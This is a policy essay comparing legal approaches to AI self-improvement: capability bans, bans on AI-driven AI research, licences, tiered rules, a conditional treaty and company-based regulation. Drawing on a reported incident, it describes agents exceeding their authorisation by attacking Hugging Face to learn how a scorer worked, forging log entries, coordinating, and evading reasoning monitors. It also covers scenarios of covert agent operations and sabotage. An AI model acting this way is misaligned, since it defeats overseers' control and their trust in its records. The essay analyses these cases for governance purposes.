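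Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

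Many of the test's tasks were impossible, which its designers had not intended. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test, a goal very close to the one OpenAI had trained them to pursue.

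Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then joined it, while a few refused. The investigators' evidence is good but incomplete. They relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 transcripts and covered only a few days in July. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

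Agents also created false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7%, according to a shorter post by Greenblatt (2026). The false entries the team found were small tests and easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But an inspector enforcing Rule A would depend on the same kind of record, so if agents learn to fool an automatic scorer by altering logs, the altered logs will mislead the inspector too.

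#### How a duty to prevent would have applied

A prosecutor could have made a strong case against OpenAI under a duty to prevent. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

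The case would be weaker on the barriers, because OpenAI had tested them and the agents got through by combining flaws that nobody had known about. Under strict liability, OpenAI would be guilty on the barriers too.

Strict liability could also make companies more secretive. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A law that punished every incident would discourage developers far more, unless it reduced the penalty for companies that reported promptly and opened their records.

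#### Other incidents and the shelved model

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

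In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". This is useful evidence because the company gave up a product over the problem, and it shows that a developer can sometimes find such a problem before release. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

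Whether training can fix the problem is disputed. After July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Greenblatt, quoted by Transformer, found this discouraging, because such a sudden drop suggests that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviours without changing what caused them. The UK institute's results support him, because when the institute simulated the summer's incidents, Astra wrote malicious code for a project outside its task and created fake identities to deceive the developers. A good score on one such test is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay within its permissions in other situations.

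#### How close this comes to self-improvement

In all these incidents, systems exceeded their permission, but neither OpenAI's account nor the investigators' main findings describe an agent that tried to train a better model. The closest the agents came was collecting access, passwords and shared tools that might be useful to the group later. Those resources would make it easier for an agent to start a training run, but it would still need a reason to do so.

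Cheating also affected training by accident. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack, and that the run had rewarded it. A system that cheats in training changes what its next version learns, even if neither the system nor its developer intends this. Rule A would not obviously cover this, because people ordered the training run and the AI only distorted it.

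Cotra, one of the investigators, expects worse in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which gives her personal view. She describes how agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models as the company builds them, and try to keep those models loyal to the group. She thinks the leading agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. The agents in this scenario don't need to build a successor, because the company does it for them, but they do have to trust the newer model.

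### Salib's argument that AI would avoid improving itself

Salib argues that an AI system able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to, because a stronger AI threatens a weaker one just as it threatens people. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a capable, goal-seeking system would act. His paper, first posted in 2023, predates agents that can do most of the engineering in a research project.

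**A successor might not share its maker's goals.** Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips. If it builds a stronger AI to collect steel, the new system may take apart the first one's hardware for the metal. If it gives the new system a copy of its goal, each may count only the clips it makes itself, so the two compete for resources. Even if both share the same reward, training can give them different goals. The first might have learned to value bending metal into clips. The second, which is better at finding efficient methods, might learn to value casting them, and would want the metal that the first needs for bending. Changing its own weights would not help the first system, since it would become something that no longer cared about bending.

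The strongest reply is that many improvements don't create a rival. A system could get faster chips, write better tools for itself, or train a narrow model that only predicts how proteins fold. It could also improve a model that belongs to somebody else and has no way to interfere with it. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, though he thinks a large enough speed-up could still change a system's goals. He also points out that building hardware takes many visible steps, so people might notice. They would be less likely to notice improvements to software. The automatic searches that already speed up computer systems produce no new agent, so a system could run hundreds of them without any risk from a successor.

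**Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger early.** He considers the order in which an AI might gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a stronger AI, and aligning a stronger AI, which means making it share one's goals. Three of the six possible orders lead to immediate and unlimited self-improvement, and in all three the AI can align a successor before it can recognise the danger. Salib thinks this very unlikely, since most people understand the danger, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects progress to level off at about human ability for a time, if the AIs have any say.

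However, an AI system may recognise a danger without acting on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why a stronger AI might threaten a weaker one. The July agents could explain why they should not attack Hugging Face, and hundreds of them attacked it anyway. They also cooperated readily with unfamiliar agents, including ones running on a different OpenAI model, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. A cautious system protecting its own goals would not behave this way, although helping an equal for a few days is much less risky than creating a more powerful system.

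A cautious system might also decide to take the risk. Salib observes that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose a system expects its developer to replace it with a model that has a 5% chance of sharing its goals. If it could build a successor with a 30% chance, it would do better to build that successor, even though the successor would probably turn against it.

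Alignment might also be easier for some systems than for people. A system only has to preserve its own goals, which may be simple, and it can test changes on confined copies of itself. Salib replies that if alignment is easy, people would probably solve it too. That is reassuring only if the two problems are equally hard, and the human problem is harder if human values are more complicated than the system's goals.

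**AIs could agree to hold back.** One reckless system could undo the caution of all the others, but Salib argues that AIs may be better than people at making binding agreements, because they might be able to inspect each other's code or predict how an exact copy will act. There may also be very few of them at first. The July agents did develop rules for when to wait and who could veto an action, but they sometimes ignored the rules or got in each other's way. They also cooperated to break into a company, so good coordination among AIs is not necessarily a good thing. Salib also suggests that AIs might prevent people from building stronger models by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, in which case a licence would have to contain sabotage instead of self-improvement.

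### What the third route adds to the case for Rule C

Salib's conclusion needs all three steps, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each step independently has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 34%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system will improve itself without being asked if any step is wrong, and a 5% chance if all are right. The overall chance is then about 21%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader who finds Salib fairly persuasive should worry only somewhat less about this route.

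Even if Salib is entirely right, a licence is not safe. A system that never wanted a successor could break into other companies, or copy its weights to a computer where a thief might find them. People could also order it to do AI research. Salib's argument excludes AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals and that people use to improve AI, a use he calls a serious danger. Most automated AI research today happens because people ask for it, so his argument gives no reason to relax a ban on such research.

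The third route gives Rule C little support for systems that cannot fully automate AI research. METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol could not do so, and the main model in the July attack was of similar scale. A ban with a threshold high enough to allow coding assistants would probably have allowed both models. The agents were dangerous because they were good at hacking, persistent and weakly supervised. An agent that is poor at choosing experiments would also have trouble improving itself, whatever its goals.

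Such systems need better containment. OpenAI found afterwards that the safeguards it normally applies to customer use could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. This is the company's own measurement, but the effect is so large that legally requiring such safeguards during internal testing would be an obvious first step, and much less burdensome than a ban.

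Containment may get harder, however. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which confirms the model's High rating for AI self-improvement. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If both trends continue, safeguards and capability tests will become less reliable as models get better at research.

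The July incident also reveals a weakness in capability tests. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time, though they ran no experiments to check. If they are right, testers who give a research project to one agent could approve a model that exceeds the threshold when a thousand copies work together. Testers enforcing Rule C would then have to test groups too, which would cost far more.

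The route is much stronger for a system that can do all of AI research alone. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not link it to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. In those nine days, agents that were only trying to pass a test did serious damage. A system that can do all of AI research and has access to many chips could use the same nine days to train a successor, and strict liability would apply only after that successor existed.

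## Comparing the two bans on the same cases, and rules that combine them

Rule C forbids research-capable systems and Rule A forbids the use of AI to train or improve AI, so they differ in which harmless things they forbid and which dangerous things they allow. The table compares them on five cases, with Rule A applied as worded, without exceptions, and Rule C's threshold set high enough to allow today's coding assistants.

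| Case | Rule C | Rule A | Mistake and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank buys a general coding model | Allowed | Allowed until the bank uses it on its own AI | Rule A costs the bank a better fraud detector |
| A drug company has a licence to use a research-capable model for drug discovery only | Forbidden | Allowed | Rule C delays medicines; Rule A leaves dangerous weights in existence |
| Staff at a laboratory direct AI that writes most of their code | Allowed | Forbidden | Rule C lets AI progress speed up; Rule A also stops safety research |
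| A weak program tunes the training of a large model | Allowed | Forbidden | Rule A wastes some computing power |
| A public model becomes research-capable after modest extra training | Allowed until someone retrains it | Allowed until someone uses it for AI research | Both rules act after the copies have spread |

### What each mistake costs

The bank breaks Rule A only when an employee asks the coding model to tune the bank's fraud detector. If the tuning would have stopped another $2 million of fraud a year (an invented figure), Rule A costs the bank that much, and it causes the same kind of needless loss at every company that trains small models for its own use. Rules about use often burden harmless users in this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for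 AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and similar services. On their reading, an employer might have owed this paperwork for using a language model to help write a job description. Rule C harms the bank more than Rule A only if Rule C's threshold is low, because the bank then loses the model for all its other work too.

Rule C looks worst in the case of the drug company. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" when Sanders and Casar announced their bill, partly because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs. How much the company loses depends on what it can use instead. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, says he thinks it could use narrower tools. He points out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about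 a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. He wants to give biologists and chemists strong tools like this. He accepts that some cures would come later and calls this "a real cost".

AlphaFold answers one kind of question, though, while a research-capable system could also read the literature, plan experiments and drop a compound that isn't working. Suppose such a system would deliver a medicine in four years, and scientists with narrow tools would need six. If the medicine saves 50,000 people a year, the two-year delay would lead to 100,000 more deaths. Aguirre replies that humanity can wait until powerful AI is safe and almost everyone will still get the benefits, but the patients who die during the wait will not.

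Rule A lets the drug company keep its system. Whether this is a mistake depends on how likely the licence is to fail, as discussed in the worked example below.

The laboratory is a hard case for both rules. Rule C would not restrict it, although METR found that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people still supervised most of the work. Rule A would stop the work, but it would also stop AI-driven research on making AI safe. In the July week that Raj describes, safety had about twice as large a share of Anthropic's AI-driven research as of its AI research overall. If that week was typical, Rule A would halt about twice as large a share of the safety work as of everything else. An exemption for safety research would encourage companies to relabel other projects as safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A narrower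 Rule A that forbids only full autonomy would avoid this problem, but it would not prevent the doubling of pace that METR found.

Banning the weak program is Rule A's clearest mistake, since nobody expects such a program to escape human control. If the program would save 3% of the computing power in a $100 million training run, Rule A costs the developer $3 million for almost no gain in safety. Rule C's tolerance also has a drawback, because small savings add up. Twenty such programs, each saving 3% of what remains, would cut the bill by about 46%. People who want slower progress may welcome the waste under Rule A, but limiting the size of training runs would slow progress more directly.

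Neither rule works for the public model. Suppose 200,000 people have downloaded a model when someone publishes a recipe that makes it research-capable for $20,000 of extra training. If Rule C covers only what a system "exhibits", each download stays legal until its owner follows the recipe in private. If it also covers a system that "can easily be modified", the phrase in the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, all 200,000 people hold an illegal system on the day the recipe appears, and most won't know it. Rule A allows the extra training if a person does it without AI help. It forbids only the research that follows, which leaves no log with any provider. The House bill's pause on fine-tuning wouldn't help much either, because officials can't see what happens on private chips.

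Regulators would have to act before a model's weights are published. Aguirre opposes exempting models with public weights from safety rules, and tells regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Under that assumption, a developer would have to test its model with the extra training already applied. The tests would cover the training recipes that testers think of, but might miss one that someone invents a year later.

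### A worked example of a licence against a ban

The drug company's case depends on whether a guarded system is more dangerous than the systems a ban would miss. The figures below are invented and only show how the comparison works.

Suppose that each year a licensed research-capable system has a 2% chance of being stolen, a 3% chance of being misused by someone with access, and a 1% chance of doing serious harm on its own. The chance of a year with none of these is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 94.1%, so the yearly risk is about 5.9%. Over five years the risk is 1 − 0.941⁵, or about 26%.

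Under Rule C, inspectors stop most research-capable systems but miss a share m. The missed systems run in secret, with poor security and no auditors, at a risk of 15% a year, or 56% over five years. Averaged over all the systems, the five-year risk is m × 56%. This is below 26%, making Rule C safer, as long as m is below about 47%.

The result depends heavily on the safeguards. If they cut the licensed system's risk to 1% a year, its five-year risk is 4.9%, and Rule C is safer only if it misses fewer than about 9% of systems.

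The example assumes that the chances are independent and stay the same every year, that a system stopped by inspectors poses no risk, and that a hidden one stays hidden for all five years. It also treats all failures as equally bad. It leaves out that some owners would evade a licence too and that a ban would discourage many companies from trying, both of which favour Rule C. The next table shows how far each of these moves the break-even.

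| Version of the example | Break-even m if the licensed risk is 5.9% a year | Break-even m if the licensed risk is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 47% | 9% |
| One system in ten would evade the licence and run hidden | 52% | 18% |
| Ten companies would hold licensed systems, but only four would defy a ban | Rule C is safer even if it misses all four | 22% |

The third version counts expected failures across all the companies. Ten licensed systems at 26% each would produce 2.6 expected failures, while four hidden systems at 56% each would produce 2.2. This is a strong argument for Rule C if the alternative is a large market in licensed systems with ordinary protection. It is much weaker if the government would license one or two systems and guard them well.

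A reader might want to raise the 1% for harm that the system does on its own, because AI agents broke out of their tests several times in 2026, whereas no one has confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. At 5%, the licensed system's five-year risk rises to 40% and the break-even to 72%. The 15% for hidden systems is the least certain figure, because nobody would have observed those systems.

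The example also leaves out the medicine. Suppose inspectors miss 20% of systems, so Rule C lowers the five-year risk from 26% to 11%, a gain of 15 percentage points. If the two-year delay causes 100,000 deaths, Rule C saves lives overall only if a failure would kill more than about 660,000 people. People who think a failure could end in human extinction will consider the delay trivial, while those who expect a failure to resemble the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, will consider the ban indefensible. Disagreement about how bad a failure would be therefore matters more here than disagreement about the exact percentages. If the licensed risk were 1% a year, the same ban would delay the medicine and also raise the five-year risk from 4.9% to 11%.

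### A licence for the ability and a ban on the act

A law could combine the two approaches. It could require a licence for any system that passes a test of research ability, and make the owner guard the weights, keep logs and admit auditors. It could also forbid anyone from letting an AI system build its successor without human involvement, whatever that system scored on the test.

This makes a wrong test result much less damaging. An owner whose harmless model scores too high has to pay for better security but keeps the product, so drafters can set the threshold far lower than they could under Rule C. The drug company keeps its system but has to secure it. The laboratory continues its work with auditors on site, and the weak program falls outside both parts of the law. The licence could also forbid the owner to publish the weights, which deals with the public model better than either ban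 does.

Some politicians have proposed parts of this. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework from Michigan senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed that would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, create an independent safety agency, and require companies to report breaches. The Sanders–Casar bill also combines a ban with licensing, but the other way round, since its ban is based on capability.

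The main weakness of a licence that depends on a model's abilities is the test for them. Like a capability-based ban, such a licence gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A law could address this by requiring every large developer to run the tests with government staff present, whether or not it suspects that a model has the abilities. Even then, abilities are hardest to measure while a model is still in training, so the weights could exist for some time before anyone knew they needed a licence.

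The threshold could also rise as models improve. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models. Legislators then don't have to update a fixed number, but this approach would work badly for research ability. A model that could automate AI research in 2028 might be far behind the newest models by 2030 and no longer meet the definition, although a thief could still use it for the same research. A licence should therefore depend on what a system can do, even if better systems exist.

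Most of what laboratories do today falls in the gap between the licence and the ban on full autonomy. This design would have protected Anthropic better against theft, but it probably wouldn't have slowed the company down.

### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre sorts systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex tasks with many steps without much supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it works across many fields, including on tasks its developers did not train it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that are strong in all three.

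Aguirre sets out the duties for each tier in an appendix.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold or GPT-4 | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
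| 4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below an agreed level. Tier 4 stays prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap. Owners of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability for any harm, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. An owner could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used at most about a tenth of the computing power the caps allow.

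The tiers handle the weak program and narrow medical tools well, because these fall in tier 0 or 1 and face few or no duties. They are much stricter on the bank. A leading coding agent today works alone for hours, covers many fields and beats experts at some engineering tasks, so it probably belongs in tier 3. Its developer would then need a guarantee that nobody yet knows how to give. In practice, tier 3 might ban the same products as a low-threshold Rule C.

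The tiers don't mention AI research, but Aguirre's method of counting computation restricts it indirectly. His total for a model includes every earlier computation that could have affected it, such as the training of a larger model that supplied its data. Suppose each model takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train and designs the next one. The first model counts as 4 × 10²⁶, the second as 8 × 10²⁶ and the third as 1.2 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap. A chain of AI systems that improve one another would therefore have to stop after two models. The count goes back only as far as the last point where a person made "a significant change to the input", so the rule works like a ban on autonomous improvement, enforced by adding up computation rather than by prosecution.

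Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model regulated under a compute threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Aguirre's count also answers this question, because it would include the compute used to train the first model unless a person contributed enough. But inspectors would again have to decide how much human work is enough, which is the hardest question in Rule A. A company could have an employee do some work between each generation of models and the next, and argue that the count starts again.

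Aguirre also admits that better methods and cheaper chips would weaken the caps, and he cites a study that found the computing power needed for a given score on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He says it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, most systems in tier 2 belong in tier 3, and the autonomy measure does little to separate them. In a note he says it would be wise to forbid systems that "can autonomously self-improve", and the word "can" makes this a capability-based ban.

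### A pause that depends on official findings

In 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a treaty that would pause AI only once public testers conclude that the danger has become unacceptable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) worked it out in detail in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and call it the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

A model comes under the treaty if its training passes a compute threshold, which AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would set and revise. The institutes then test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, from misuse or from loss of control, the state where it is being developed must make sure the work stops. Unlike several rival plans,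 the treaty would not let an international laboratory continue above the limit, so automated AI research couldn't move there.

Unlike Rule C, the treaty punishes nobody for having trained a capable model, and the drug company loses its system only if the testers find a specific reason. Unlike Rule A, the treaty does not need to define AI research. The laboratory whose staff direct AI could continue until the institutes judged that the pace itself had become dangerous.

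The treaty relies on tests that are not yet reliable enough for this purpose. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot act as a "certification" that a system is safe. They also describe a dispute over the burden of proof. One researcher, Righetti, wants tests so clear that a bad result would persuade policymakers to stop, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Others say that developers should have to show that a model is safe. The treaty's wording supports both positions. It says that institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. If the institutes are unsure, the model could continue under the second sentence but not under the first.

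A finding that a model is research-capable may also come too late. Aguirre warns against building systems first and judging their safety afterwards, because a company that has spent heavily on a system will push to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it. If an institute stops a research-capable model halfway through development, somebody must still guard or destroy its weights.

Enforcement would rest with states. Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty needs both the United States and China, and that institutes would probably have to accept each other's results, because the home institute may be the only one with clearance for the deepest tests. American officials would then have to trust Chinese test results on Chinese models, and vice versa. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* doubted that the leading countries would give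 up their advantage, and pointed to the long struggle over limits on carbon emissions.

Two American bills contain weaker versions of the same idea. Crowell & Moring reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use matters because automated AI research happens inside companies. But if that research makes each model only a little faster to build than the last, the risk might never look imminent.

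The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. It probably would not cover a research system that a laboratory keeps for its own use either.

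### Rules on companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier rather than particular models or uses. In their sample text, the law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. They expect frontier development to involve five to ten American firms.

Spending is easier to check than research ability, and the result doesn't depend on how hard anyone tests. The paper uses o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to show why a trigger based on the model works less well than one based on the company. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it was almost certainly trained with too little computation to meet a proposed Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A trigger based on the company would have covered it. It would also cover groups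 of small models that work together, stolen research secrets and weak checks on staff, none of which can be seen from the properties of a single model.

The proposal specifies who must comply but leaves the requirements open. These could range from publishing safety information to hosting permanent government inspectors, as nuclear plants do. They could also include either ban. For example, a law might forbid covered companies to let AI develop AI without human involvement but exempt everyone else, so the bank could tune its fraud detector.

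Companies might split to stay below the limit. A firm that spends $1.8 billion could move half of its work to a sister company, so that each spends $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that such splits would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Their reply seems right for deliberate evasion.

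Automation poses a harder problem because it can lower the cost of the research. If AI agents cut the cost of a $2 billion programme by 60%, the company spends $800 million and falls below the law's spending limit without hiding anything. The law would then stop applying just as the research became most automated. Regulators could lower the limit, or count computing power at market prices, but they would have to notice the change quickly.

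Another version would hand much of the rule-making to the industry. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in July that the executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Such a body could update a definition of automated AI research faster than Congress could. Critics fear that the industry would capture it, or that its rules would stifle the industry. Capture seems the more serious risk for a ban on AI-driven research, since the members would be writing limits on the work that matters most to them.

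No company-based rule covers someone who steals a model or retrains a downloaded one on rented chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that. They think strict limits on who may possess and use powerful models might then become necessary. But they doubt these limits would work for long without close cooperation between countries, and they see serious risks to personal liberty.
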